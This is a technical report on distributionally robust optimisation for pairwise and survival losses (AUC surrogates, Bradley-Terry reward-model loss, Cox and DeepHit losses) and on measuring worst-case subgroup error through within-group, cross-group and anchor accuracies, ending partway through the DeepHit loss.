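# Distributionally robust optimisation for pairwise losses and worst-case subgroup error

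## What are pairwise losses and distributionally robust optimisation?

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) fits a statistical model by minimising its error under the least favourable reweighting of the training data, within limits that the modeller sets. Ordinary training minimises the average error on those data. A reweighting can represent a subgroup of the population, so a model with low error under every allowed reweighting also has low error on every sufficiently large subgroup. A pairwise loss is a training criterion whose terms each compare two examples, for instance by penalising a model that scores the worse one higher. Developers use pairwise losses to train search rankings, medical risk scores and the reward models used to tune chat assistants. Most DRO theory assumes that each term of the loss depends on a single example, which is not true of pairwise losses.

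### Low averages and badly served minorities

Let $\ell(\theta; z)$ be the loss, a number that measures how badly a model with parameters $\theta$ does on the example $z$. Average-loss training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation, chooses the $\theta$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta; z_i)$$

over the $n$ training examples. Every example counts equally, so a group's influence is proportional to its size. Suppose that a majority of 90% has a loss of 0.1 and a minority of 10% has a loss of 2.0. The average is 0.29, which looks respectable. Now suppose that some change in the parameters would halve the majority's loss to 0.05 and push the minority's up to 2.3. The average falls to 0.275, so average-loss training makes the change.

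Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, call this pattern of low overall loss but high loss for some small group representation disparity. In one example, they estimate a median for users on a line, with 90% around −1 and 10% around 1, where the loss is the distance from the estimate to the user. Minimising the average loss gives an estimate of about −1, while the estimate that is fair to both groups is 0. The gap can widen with repeated training if badly served users leave, because the next round of data contains fewer of them and the retrained model serves the rest even worse. In one simulation, two groups began with equal sizes and similar, high accuracy, but after 500 rounds one of them had almost vanished from the data.

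Real models show such gaps too. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a set of bird photographs called Waterbirds, in which waterbirds mostly appear against water and landbirds mostly against land. A standard image classifier, trained to minimise average loss, reached 97.3% accuracy on the test photographs and 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, trained a model to predict deaths in hospital from the records of about 212,000 patients. Its AUC (a measure of ranking on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.827 overall, 0.89 for patients between 30 and 45, and 0.73 for both the youngest and the oldest group. The estimate for the youngest group is imprecise (95% interval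 0.64 to 0.80) because few of them die, while the estimate for the oldest is much more precise (0.70 to 0.75).

### Losses that compare two examples

AUC is itself a pairwise quantity. If each patient who died is paired with each patient who survived, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the model gives the higher risk score to the patient who died. For example, if two patients who died have scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two survivors have 0.6 and 0.2, the model orders three of the four pairs correctly and its AUC is 0.75.

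A count like this is useless for training by gradients, because a small change in a score usually leaves every pair in the same order. Modellers therefore train on a surrogate, a smooth function that is large for wrongly ordered pairs and small for correctly ordered ones. A common choice, for a model that gives the score $f(x)$, is

$$\frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,y_j=0}\log\left(1+e^{-(f(x_i)-f(x_j))}\right),$$

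where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. Each example turns up in many terms. With the four patients above, a change to the score of 0.4 alters two of the four terms, and each of those terms also contains a survivor.

Reward models use a loss named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published a model of paired comparisons in 1952. A reward model gives a score $r(x, y)$ to a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The Bradley-Terry model takes the probability that a person prefers one response to another to be $\sigma(d)=1/(1+e^{-d})$, where $d$ is the difference between the two scores. The loss is minus the logarithm of that probability for the choice that the person made:

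$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{preferred}})-r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big).$$

The loss is 0.13 when the preferred response scores 2 points higher than the other, 0.69 when the scores are equal, and 2.13 when the preferred response scores 2 points lower. It depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 points to every response to a prompt doesn't change it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on such comparisons without a separate reward model, has a loss of the same form.

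Since $-\log\sigma(d)=\log(1+e^{-d})$, the Bradley-Terry loss and the AUC surrogate above apply the same function to a difference of scores. For AUC, the training procedure forms the pairs from a list of single examples, whereas preference data arrive as pairs that a person or another model has already compared. A modeller can therefore treat each preference comparison as one data point, though separate comparisons may share a prompt, a response or an annotator.

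Some losses compare one example with many at once. Hu and Chen (2024), in *Fairness in Survival Analysis with Distributionally Robust Optimization*, work on survival analysis, the prediction of how long it takes until an event such as a death. The standard model there is the Cox model. Its loss for a patient $i$ who died at time $Y_i$ is

$$-\Big[f(x_i)-\log\sum_{j:\,Y_j\ge Y_i}e^{f(x_j)}\Big],$$

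and the sum runs over everybody still under observation at that moment, including the patient who died. With only two patients in the sum it reduces to the Bradley-Terry loss. A loss is non-decomposable if no one can write it as a sum of terms that each depend on one example. The AUC surrogate and the Cox loss are both of this kind.

### The worst case over a set of distributions

DRO replaces the average by a maximum over distributions:

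$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{Q\in\mathcal{U}(P)}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta;z)\big].$$

Here $P$ is the training distribution and $\mathcal{U}(P)$ is the ambiguity set, often called the uncertainty set. On $n$ data points, most ambiguity sets limit how far the example weights $q_1,\dots,q_n$ can differ from $1/n$, the weight each example gets in average-loss training.

| Ambiguity set | Distributions in the set | What fixes its size |
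|---|---|---|
| CVaR (conditional value at risk) | Reweightings that give no example more than $1/\alpha$ times its usual weight | The minimum subgroup share $\alpha$ |
| Chi-squared | Reweightings for which the average of $(nq_i-1)^2$ is at most $r$ | The radius $r$ |
| KL (Kullback-Leibler) | Reweightings for which the average of $nq_i\log(nq_i)$ is at most a set value | That value |
| Wasserstein | Distributions within reach if probability mass moves a limited distance | The distance |
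| Labelled groups | Mixtures of the groups in any proportions | The list of groups |

*Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018) treats chi-squared and KL as members of one family of divergences, with CVaR as the limit at one end. They differ in how strongly they penalise large weights. KL penalises them least of the three, so its worst-case population loss can be infinite when the loss has a heavy tail. Wasserstein sets, unlike these, can contain examples that do not occur in the training data, which makes them useful when the concern is slightly altered inputs. However, they make the problem harder to compute, and a limit on distance does not translate into a limit on subgroup size.

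These definitions weight single examples or labelled groups. With a pairwise loss, a modeller could also reweight pairs, prompts or annotators, and that choice determines whose error the worst case covers.

### CVaR, chi-squared and the threshold

*Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) caps each weight at $1/(\alpha n)$ for CVaR on $n$ data points. Take five examples with losses 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 2.0, whose mean is 0.6. At $\alpha=0.4$ the cap is $1/(0.4\times5)=0.5$. The worst allowed weighting puts half the weight on 2.0 and half on 0.4, so CVaR is 1.2. At $\alpha=0.2$ the cap is 1, all the weight goes to the largest loss, and CVaR is 2.0. At $\alpha=1$ the cap is 0.2, so every weight must be 0.2 and CVaR equals the mean. When $\alpha n$ is a whole number, CVaR is the average of the $\alpha n$ largest losses.

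The maximum over weights equals a minimum over one number, $\eta$:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha=\min_{\eta}\left\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\ell(\theta;z_i)-\eta\big)_+\right\},$$

where $(a)_+$ is $a$ if $a$ is positive and zero otherwise. This is the dual form, and a short argument shows where it comes from. Fix any $\eta$. The weights sum to one, so the weighted loss is $\eta$ plus the weighted sum of the differences $\ell_i-\eta$. Dropping the negative differences can only raise that sum, and so can raising every remaining weight to the cap. Each $\eta$ therefore gives an upper bound on the worst case. The bound is exact when $\eta$ sits at the boundary between the worst $\alpha$ fraction and the rest. In the example with $\alpha=0.4$, setting $\eta=0.4$ gives $0.4+0.5\times1.6=1.2$, as before.

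The number $\eta$ acts as a threshold. An example whose loss lies below it adds nothing to the objective or the gradient. If the losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 all rose to 0.4, the mean would go from 0.6 to 0.72, but CVaR at $\alpha=0.4$ would stay at 1.2. Training on CVaR therefore doesn't penalise lower accuracy on easy examples, as long as they remain easier than the worst $\alpha$ fraction. The threshold also moves during training, because each model update changes which examples are hard.

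The dual lets a modeller minimise over $\theta$ and $\eta$ together by ordinary gradient methods. A popular shortcut computes the worst case inside each small random batch, but this underestimates the true worst case. With batches of a single example there is nothing to reweight, so the average over batches is just the ordinary average loss, 0.6. Levy and colleagues prove that for CVaR the shortfall shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{\alpha b}$, up to a constant, for batches of size $b$, so small subgroups need larger batches. In their experiments on digits and on the ImageNet photographs, the shortfall was negligible for batches of about 10 or more.

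Chi-squared DRO has a similar dual, which Duchi and Namkoong derive:

$$\min_{\eta}\left\{\eta+\sqrt{1+r}\;\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\ell(\theta;z_i)-\eta\big)_+^2}\right\}.$$

There is still a threshold $\eta$, but because of the square, an example's weight grows with its distance above $\eta$, whereas CVaR gives every example above the threshold the same weight. In the running example, $r=1.5$ is the smallest radius at which the set contains the weighting that puts half the weight on each of the losses 0.4 and 2.0. The worst case is 1.47 instead of 1.2, because the set also contains more uneven weightings, the worst of which puts 0.68 on the largest loss. The threshold is about 0.02, below every loss, so all five examples keep some weight. At $r=3$ the threshold rises to 0.24, the two smallest losses get zero weight, and the worst case is 1.82.

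Papers scale the chi-squared divergence differently. Levy and colleagues, like Duchi and Namkoong, include a factor of one half, so their radius $\rho$ corresponds to $r=2\rho$ here. Hashimoto and colleagues, like Hu and Chen, define the divergence without the half but use the dual constant for the version with it. Their objective therefore covers a radius twice as large as the stated one, so their bounds on subgroup loss still hold but are looser.

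To train with this dual, Hu and Chen alternate between two steps. They hold the model fixed and find the best $\eta$ by binary search, which works because the objective is convex in $\eta$. They then hold $\eta$ fixed and take a gradient step on the model.

### Subgroups that nobody has named

CVaR is useful for fairness because it bounds the average loss of every large enough subgroup, and the modeller does not need to know who belongs to which. Take any subgroup of $m$ training examples, with $m$ at least $\alpha n$. Its average loss is a weighted average that gives each member weight $1/m$ and everybody else zero. Since $1/m$ is at most $1/(\alpha n)$, these weights respect the cap, so the worst case over all admissible weights is at least the subgroup's own average. With the five losses and $\alpha=0.4$, every subgroup of two or more examples has an average loss of at most 1.2. For instance,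 the examples with losses 0.3 and 2.0 average 1.15.

The same reasoning works for whole populations. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, describe a subpopulation $Q$ as a component of a mixture, $P=\beta Q+(1-\beta)Q'$, with a share $\beta$ of at least $\alpha$. Because $\beta Q$ can nowhere exceed $P$, the density of $Q$ relative to $P$ is at most $1/\beta$, and so at most $1/\alpha$, which means $Q$ is in the CVaR set. Duchi and Namkoong point out that the converse also holds. The set contains only subpopulations of this kind, so CVaR equals the loss of the worst one. For chi-squared DRO, Hashimoto and colleagues prove that the robust loss is an upper bound on the worst subpopulation's loss, provided the radius is large enough for the chosen $\alpha$.

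In many applications nobody could list the groups. Hu and Chen mention subgroups at the intersection of several attributes, such as an age band within one race and gender, where even the choice of age bands is arbitrary. Duchi and colleagues note that US law bars lenders from asking most loan applicants about race. With CVaR or chi-squared DRO, the modeller supplies one number, $\alpha$, instead of a list. A subgroup with a share smaller than $\alpha$ has no guarantee of its own, although it may be part of a larger subgroup that does.

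The effect of $\alpha$ on a model is easiest to see in one of Duchi and Namkoong's theoretical cases, estimating a mean from a mixture of populations. If 90% of people lie around 0 and 10% around 10, and the loss is the squared distance, the estimate at $\alpha=1$ is the ordinary mean, 1. As $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero, the estimate approaches 5, midway between the two populations. The procedure does not need to be given the number of populations or their locations.

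The bound can be loose because the worst $\alpha$ fraction of the data need not resemble any group of interest. According to Hashimoto and colleagues, the bound is tight if everybody within a group has about the same loss. It is loose if a group that does well on average contains a few members with very high losses, because DRO then gives those members more weight. The problem is clearest for a loss that is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. A classifier that misclassifies 10% of examples has a CVaR of 1 at $\alpha=0.1$, whether the errors fall on one minority or are scattered at random.

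Duchi and colleagues respond by narrowing the ambiguity set. They let the distribution of inputs shift but fix the distribution of labels given an input, so random label noise averages out before they take the worst case. Their bound is tighter, but it depends on inputs and labels relating in the same way in every subgroup. They doubt that this holds for problems such as predicting reoffending, where unmeasured variables such as income affect the outcome, and they extend the method to allow for such variables.

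*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) compared CVaR DRO with a cruder method that also needs no group labels in the training data. The method trains one model on average loss, then trains a second with extra weight on the training examples the first got wrong. Its worst-group accuracy was substantially higher than that of CVaR DRO in the datasets tested. A valid bound on the loss of every large subgroup therefore does not guarantee that a method will have the highest accuracy on the worst labelled group. However, Liu and colleagues tuned their method using group labels on a small validation set, and found those labels essential.

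### Group DRO

If the training data do come with group labels, the modeller can use them directly. Group DRO takes the worst case over all mixtures of the labelled groups. A mixture's loss is a weighted average of the groups' losses and cannot exceed the largest of them, so the objective is the largest group average:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;z)\big].$$

Group DRO covers each group regardless of its size. The smallest group in Waterbirds, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training photographs. To cover a group that small, CVaR would need an $\alpha$ of about 0.012, and it would then focus on the 56 photographs with the highest loss, whichever groups they came from. Group DRO covers the 56 photographs labelled as waterbirds on land, but it does not protect a subgroup inside one of its groups.

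Sagawa and colleagues solve the problem by alternating updates. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group, and the weights sum to one. Each round goes as follows:

1. Draw a group at random and an example from it, and compute the loss.
2. Multiply the group's weight by the exponential of a step size times that loss.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they sum to one again.
4. Take a gradient step on the model, scaled by the group's new weight.

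Suppose that two groups start with weights of 0.5 each and have losses of 0.1 and 2.0, and that the step size for the weights is 0.5. The weight of the group with the higher loss rises to 0.72 after both weights are updated once, and to 0.87 after a second update. As that group's loss falls, its weight grows more slowly, and another group's weight can overtake it. An earlier algorithm switched at each step to the group with the highest average loss, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. With gradual weight updates, they proved that for convex losses the error falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds.

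Fixing the weights in advance, in inverse proportion to group size, is simpler but may not give the same solution. For convex losses, some set of fixed weights does give the DRO solution, but finding them requires solving the DRO problem first. For non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, such weights may not exist. In the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, inverse-size weights came close to group DRO on Waterbirds, with a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% against 91.4%. On MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, they reached 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for average-loss training and 77.7% for group DRO. All these models used regularisation tuned for the worst group. Without it, a large network can fit every training example, which removes the advantage of group DRO.

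Pfohl and colleagues found much less benefit from group DRO. They tested it and several variants on five prediction tasks from three databases of hospital records. With few exceptions, training on the average loss over all patients did at least as well for every subgroup. One variant compared the groups by AUC instead of average loss. When the task was to predict hospital deaths and patients were grouped by age, this variant lost more performance than any other DRO objective.

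## What is a subgroup's error when every loss term compares two examples?

When each loss term depends on one example, a subgroup's error is the average loss of its members. A pairwise loss term may compare people from different groups, so the modeller has to decide how to assign its error to those groups. Pfohl and colleagues calculated a separate AUC for each age group, counting only pairs of patients within that group. A hospital that ranks all its patients on one list would also want to know how well the model orders young patients relative to old ones.

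### Pairs within and across groups

A group of 100 people, 10 of whom belong to a minority, forms 4,950 pairs. Only 45 of these (0.9%) lie inside the minority, 900 (18.2%) join a minority member to a majority member, and 4,005 (80.9%) lie inside the majority. In a large population, a subgroup with a share $p$ of the people contains about $p^2$ of the pairs, so a minimum subgroup share of 10% of people corresponds to about 1% of pairs.

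A modeller can measure three errors on these pairs. Within-group error is the share of pairs inside one group that the model orders wrongly. Cross-group error is the same share for pairs with one member from each of two groups. It has a direction, because the model may often be wrong when the minority member should come first but rarely wrong when the majority member should. Anchor error is the share of wrongly ordered pairs between one example, the anchor, and references from the whole population. A group's anchor error is the average over its members. In the population of 100, each minority member has 99 possible references, 90 of them in the majority, so the minority's anchor error depends mostly on cross-group pairs.

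These errors can be completely different. Suppose that group A has 90 people and group B has 10, and that half of each group are positives, whom the model should rank above the negatives. A's positives score 0.9 and its negatives 0.8, while B's positives score 0.4 and its negatives 0.3. The model ranks the people within each group perfectly, but it scores every positive in B below every negative in A. The table shows the share of pairs in the right order.

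| Pairs counted | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| The group's positives with its own negatives | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The group's positives with the other group's negatives | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| The group's positives as anchors, with all negatives | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| The group's negatives as anchors, with all positives | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The overall AUC is 0.91 because 225 of the 2,500 positive-negative pairs are in the wrong order. Adding 0.45 to every score in B would correct the order of all 225 without changing the order within B. More generally, any strictly increasing transformation of one group's scores leaves its within-group AUC unchanged, so comparing within-group AUCs cannot reveal that one group's scores are all too low.

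The last two rows of the table show that group B has the higher error when positives are the anchors and group A has the higher error when negatives are, even though the same 225 pairs are wrong in both cases. A DRO method that reweights anchors by their loss would therefore shift weight towards B's positives or A's negatives, depending on whether the modeller chose positives or negatives as anchors.

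### Cross-group AUC

Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, define a cross-group AUC, which they call xAUC:

$$\text{xAUC}(a,b)=\Pr\big[R_1^a>R_0^b\big].$$

Here $R_1^a$ is the score of a random positive from group $a$, and $R_0^b$ is the score of a random negative from group $b$. When $a=b$, this is the within-group AUC. They show that the overall AUC is an average over all pairs of groups $(a,b)$, weighted by group $a$'s share of the positives times group $b$'s share of the negatives. They also define "balanced" versions that compare one group's positives with all negatives, or its negatives with all positives, which are anchor accuracies in this report's terms.

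Kallus and Zhou's main example is COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had alleged racial bias because the tool's error rates differed between Black and white defendants. The tool's developer replied, among other things, that its within-group AUCs were about equal. Kallus and Zhou trained their own logistic regression on the COMPAS data, with people who did not reoffend within two years as the positives and violent reoffenders as the negatives. The within-group AUC was slightly higher for Black defendants (0.737) than for white defendants (0.701), but comparisons across groups favoured white defendants. A white defendant who did not reoffend scored above a Black violent reoffender in 81.3% of pairs, while a Black defendant who did not reoffend scored above a white violent reoffender in only 60.4%. The standard errors are about 0.02,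 so the gap of 0.21 is not plausibly due to chance.

The anchor accuracies reverse, as in the table above. Accuracy is lower for Black defendants when non-reoffenders are the anchors (0.698 against 0.781), and lower for white defendants when violent reoffenders are the anchors (0.641 against 0.766). The lower accuracy for white reoffenders works in their favour, because the model often gives them better scores than people who did not reoffend. Kallus and Zhou describe this as an inordinate benefit of the doubt. Before protecting the group with the largest anchor error, a modeller needs to check whether the errors hurt or help its members.

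Cross-group AUCs can differ even when within-group AUCs are equal. In the Framingham heart study data, the AUC for predicting coronary heart disease was 0.768 both for women and for everyone else. Yet women who developed the disease scored above healthy people in the other group in 73.7% of pairs, while people in the other group who developed it scored above healthy women in 79.5%. Training on a pairwise objective does not by itself remove such gaps. RankBoost, an algorithm designed for ranking, gave cross-group AUCs of 0.599 and 0.827 on the COMPAS data, close to those of the logistic regression.

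Kallus and Zhou nearly equalised the two cross-group AUCs by applying an increasing transformation to Black defendants' scores. The cross-group AUCs became 0.724 and 0.716, and the overall AUC fell from 0.743 to 0.730. They present this as an illustration and warn that adjusting scores by group may be impractical or unfair to individuals. They also note that treating a cross-group gap as unjust involves an assumption when reoffending rates differ between groups. The metric gives equal weight to each group's non-reoffenders, however many there are.

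A group average can also hide large differences between the group's members. Kallus and Zhou therefore calculated the cross-group accuracy for individual defendants, and found 15 white reoffenders whom the model ranked above nearly all Black non-reoffenders. A method that reweights people needs an error for each person, which these individual accuracies provide.

### Rankings and recommendations

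The same issue arises in recommender systems, where the groups contain items instead of people. Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons*, measure how often a system ranks an item the user clicked above a relevant item the user didn't click. In their example, groups A and B have three items each. In the first case, the system ranks them A2, A3, B1, A1, B2, B3 and the user clicks A1. In the second, it ranks them A1, A2, A3, B1, B2, B3 and the user clicks B1. Both clicked items rank above two of the other five, so their anchor accuracy is 2/5. But A1 ranks below both other A items and above two of the three B items, while B1 ranks above both other B items and below every A item. Beutel and colleagues consider the second case worse, because the system ranks one group higher regardless of what the user wants.

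They therefore report accuracy separately for pairs within a group and pairs across groups. They also compare only items with the same engagement after the click, such as time spent reading, since a metric based on clicks alone could favour clickbait. Ordinary click records would bias the comparison because users click more on items near the top, so for a small fraction of queries the system put two randomly chosen relevant items in the second and third positions, in random order, and recorded which one the user clicked.

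Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues (2019), in *Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression*, extend these definitions to any number of groups. With $K$ groups there are $K^2$ accuracies, one for each combination of the group that should rank higher and the group that should rank lower. They illustrate this with a system that should rank cheap restaurants above expensive ones:

| Cheap restaurant | Expensive French | Expensive Mexican | Expensive Chinese | Row mean |
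|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Mexican | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Chinese | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Column mean | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.65 |

The diagonal entries are within-group accuracies, and the means, weighted by how often each combination occurs, are anchor accuracies. The lowest entry, 0.55, is for cheap Mexican restaurants against expensive Chinese ones. By row, cheap Mexican and cheap Chinese restaurants tie for worst at 0.60. By column, and on the diagonal, the worst group is Chinese restaurants at 0.56. So "the worst group" is ambiguous until the modeller specifies which of these measures to use.

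The choice of which pairs to count in a subgroup's error depends partly on how good the labels are. Narasimhan and colleagues found that raters were sometimes less consistent when comparing examples from different groups. If sports fans rate sports videos and cooks rate cooking shows, few people may be able to judge a sports video against a cooking show. A modeller might then care only about within-group accuracy. But within-group accuracy is not enough when a score is used to allocate a scarce resource across the whole population.

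Narasimhan and colleagues trained models to maximise the lowest of several accuracies, which is a form of group DRO on pairs. In a simulation where 10% of candidates belonged to a minority, ordinary training reached an AUC of 0.92, but its two cross-group accuracies differed by 0.28. Maximising the lowest of three values, the two cross-group accuracies and the overall AUC, cut the difference to 0.02 but lowered the AUC to 0.86. In a search for experts on 48 topics, the ordinary model used gender as a strong signal and often ranked women above men. There, the difference fell from 0.96 to 0.14 with almost no change in AUC. When the task was matching businesses to queries, however, the difference was between anchor accuracies, and it rose slightly, from 0.06 to 0.07.

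That last result is possible because a high minimum and a small gap are different goals. In a simulation with three groups, Narasimhan and colleagues compared maximising the lowest anchor accuracy with requiring all three accuracies to be nearly equal. The equality requirement produced a smaller gap but lower accuracy for all three groups.

### Survival times and the C-index

With survival times, the order of some pairs is unknown. If one patient died after two years and another left the study after three, the patient who died had the shorter survival time. If the other patient had left after one year, nobody would know who lived longer. The C-index counts only comparable pairs, those whose order is known.

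Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Predictions*, define a group-conditional C-index, xCI, as the probability that the model gives the higher risk to the person whose event comes first, when that person belongs to group $a$ and the other to group $b$:

$$\text{xCI}_{a,b}=\Pr\big(R_i>R_j\mid T_i<T_j,\;G_i=a,\;G_j=b\big).$$

Wang and colleagues prove that the overall C-index is a weighted average of these values over all ordered pairs of groups. Patients who leave the study early can distort an estimate, because their departure removes some kinds of pair more often than others. To correct for this, the method gives more weight to pairs that were unlikely to remain observable. The work is motivated by how care is allocated. For example, doctors use an equation for the risk of kidney failure to decide whom to refer to a specialist first. Such a score can rank patients well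 within every group yet consistently place one group's patients too late in the queue.

Concordance imparity is an earlier metric, which Zhang and Weiss (2022), in *Longitudinal Fairness with Censorship*, calculate in the following way:

1. Compare each person with everybody else in the dataset, skipping pairs whose order is unknown.
2. Credit that person's group with 1 for a correct order and 0.5 for tied scores. Slightly different rules apply when two people have the same survival time.
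3. Divide each group's credit by its number of comparisons, which gives its concordance fraction.
4. Take the largest difference between two groups' concordance fractions.

The 2022 algorithm for concordance imparity compares people across groups as well as within them, so its concordance fraction is an anchor accuracy. Wang and colleagues, citing a 2021 paper by Zhang and Weiss, describe the measure as a difference between group-specific C-indices, which could suggest that the comparisons stay within each group. The concordance fraction also counts each person both as the one who should have the higher risk and as the one who should have the lower. With pairs counted this way, group A in the example scores 0.95 and group B scores 0.55. B would also score 0.55 if the model ranked all of B above all of A. Concordance imparity can therefore show that the model places a group badly, but not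 whether it ranks the group too high or too low.

Concordance imparity measures the difference between groups, so it is zero for a model with a poor concordance fraction of 0.6 in each of two groups. It is 0.2 for a model with fractions of 0.9 and 0.7, although both groups are better off under that model. The worst-group C-index, which is the lowest C-index of any group, instead ranks the second model higher. It too can use either within-group or anchor comparisons. *Distributionally Robust Survival Analysis* (2022) contrasts concordance imparity with a metric that compares the groups' average predicted outcomes. Such a metric would penalise a model for predicting that old people die sooner than young people, even when the prediction is right.

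Hu and Chen evaluate their models with concordance imparity, and their training objective is also a kind of anchor error. They define an individual's risk as the expected loss when that person is compared with randomly drawn reference examples. The objective and the metric don't exactly match, because in the Cox loss only patients whose death was observed have a loss of their own. If the model gives a high risk to somebody who outlives the study, the mistake raises other patients' losses but that person's own loss stays at zero. The concordance fraction counts the mistake against the groups of both people in the pair.

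### How precisely can a group's pairwise error be measured?

Pairs are so numerous that a pairwise metric can look far more precise than it is. Twenty positives and twenty negatives form 400 pairs. If the AUC is 0.7 and the pairs were independent, its standard error would be $\sqrt{0.7\times0.3/400}=0.023$. But each person appears in 20 pairs, and one positive with an unusually low score can spoil all 20 at once. James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published a formula in 1982 that allows for this. For an AUC of $A$, the squared standard error is

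$$\frac{A(1-A)+(n_+-1)(Q_1-A^2)+(n_--1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_+n_-},$$

where $Q_1$ is the probability that two random positives both score above the same negative, and $Q_2$ is the probability that one positive scores above two random negatives. Under their assumptions about how the scores are distributed, $Q_1=A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2=2A^2/(1+A)$. For 20 positives and 20 negatives this gives a standard error of 0.083, more than three times the naive value. The 400 pairs contain about as much information as 30 independent ones, and a 95% interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.86.

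Adding more people from the larger class does little to improve precision. With 20 positives, increasing the negatives from 20 to 2,000 gives 100 times as many pairs but only lowers the standard error to 0.066. This is why Pfohl and colleagues estimated the AUC less precisely for their youngest patients than for their oldest. About 170 of the 24,638 patients under 30 died, compared with about 1,440 of the 35,206 patients over 75.

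For the same reason, anchor accuracy is only somewhat easier to estimate than within-group accuracy. Narasimhan and colleagues suggest averaging over the other groups when $K^2$ separate accuracies are too many to estimate reliably. In the population of 100, the minority's five positives form 25 pairs with its own negatives and 250 with all negatives. At an AUC of 0.7, the formula gives a standard error of about 0.17 for the 25 pairs and 0.14 for the 250. The drop is small because both sets of pairs use the same five positives. The standard error within the majority is about 0.055.

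The lowest of several groups' estimated AUCs is biased downwards. Suppose five groups all have a true AUC of 0.7, and each estimate has an independent, roughly normal error with a standard error of 0.083. The lowest of the five estimates will average about 0.60, because it usually comes from a group whose error is negative. With ten such groups it averages about 0.57. The largest gap between groups is likewise biased upwards, and would average 0.19 for the five identical groups. A measured concordance imparity above zero is therefore weak evidence of unequal treatment when the groups are small. The bias in the minimum shrinks if one group's true AUC is far below the rest, because that group then nearly always has the lowest estimate.

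One remedy is to identify the worst group on one part of the data and measure its accuracy on another. This gives an unbiased estimate for the chosen group, although a different group may actually be the worst. The noise also affects model selection. Pfohl and colleagues chose models by worst-group AUC on validation data. For predicting hospital deaths, this raised the overall AUC by about 0.007 but did not improve the worst-group AUC on the test data. Noise in the minimum AUC across groups may be one reason, though they did not test this.

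The bootstrap estimates sampling error by drawing new datasets, with replacement, from the original one. For a pairwise metric, it has to draw people and then form all the pairs between them. If it draws the same positive twice, all of that person's pairs count twice, which reproduces the dependence between pairs. Drawing from the list of 400 pairs would treat them as independent and give the misleading 0.023 again. Pfohl and colleagues drew 1,000 resamples of their test set and calculated the difference between two models on each one, so that both were evaluated on the same patients. Kallus and Zhou point to a method by DeLong and colleagues that is exact for large samples and needs no resampling. The bootstrap does not remove the downward bias of a minimum, because each resample adds noise to estimates that are already noisy, making the resampled minimum lower still on average.

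Sometimes the people or items are not independent either. In the expert search, the system ranks 200 candidates for each of 48 topics and compares candidates only within a topic, so the bootstrap should resample whole topics. Preference data need similar care when comparisons share a prompt or an annotator.

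## Why does the standard theory fail when loss terms share examples?

Dependence between pairs makes a subgroup's error hard to measure, and it also causes problems in training. DRO assumes that each example has its own loss, which doesn't change when other examples are reweighted. Survival losses are a clear example of what happens when this assumption fails.

### The Cox and DeepHit losses

A survival dataset records features $X_i$, a time $Y_i$ and an indicator $\Delta_i$ for each patient $i$. If the patient died during the study, $\Delta_i=1$ and $Y_i$ is the survival time. If the patient left early or outlived the study, $\Delta_i=0$ and $Y_i$ is the time of the last observation. We know only that this patient, called censored, survived at least until $Y_i$.

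The Cox model gives each patient a risk score $f(x)$. It assumes that a patient still alive at time $t$ dies at rate $h_0(t)e^{f(x)}$, with the same baseline $h_0$ for everybody. If somebody dies at time $Y_i$, the baseline cancels and the probability that it is patient $i$ is $e^{f(X_i)}$ divided by the sum of $e^{f(X_j)}$ over everyone still under observation. For a patient who died, the Cox loss given earlier is minus the logarithm of this probability, and for a censored patient it is zero.

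Suppose three patients die in the order 1, 2, 3, with $e^{f}$ values of 1, 1 and 4. Their losses are $\log 6=1.79$, $\log 5=1.61$ and 0. The model's mistake is the high score for patient 3, who lived longest, but it raises only the other two patients' losses. Lowering patient 3's value to 1 would reduce those losses to 1.10 and 0.69 and leave patient 3's own loss at 0.

DeepHit, a neural survival model, divides time into steps and predicts the probability of death at each one. Adding up the later steps gives $S_k(x)$, the predicted probability of surviving beyond step $k$. If $k_i$ is the step that contains $Y_i$, patient $i$'s loss is

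$$L_i^{\text{DeepHit}}=\beta\,N_i+(1-\beta)\,\frac{\Delta_i}{n}\sum_{j:\,k_j>k_i}\exp\!\left(\frac{S_{k_i}(X_i)-S_{k_i}(X_j)}{\sigma}\right).$$

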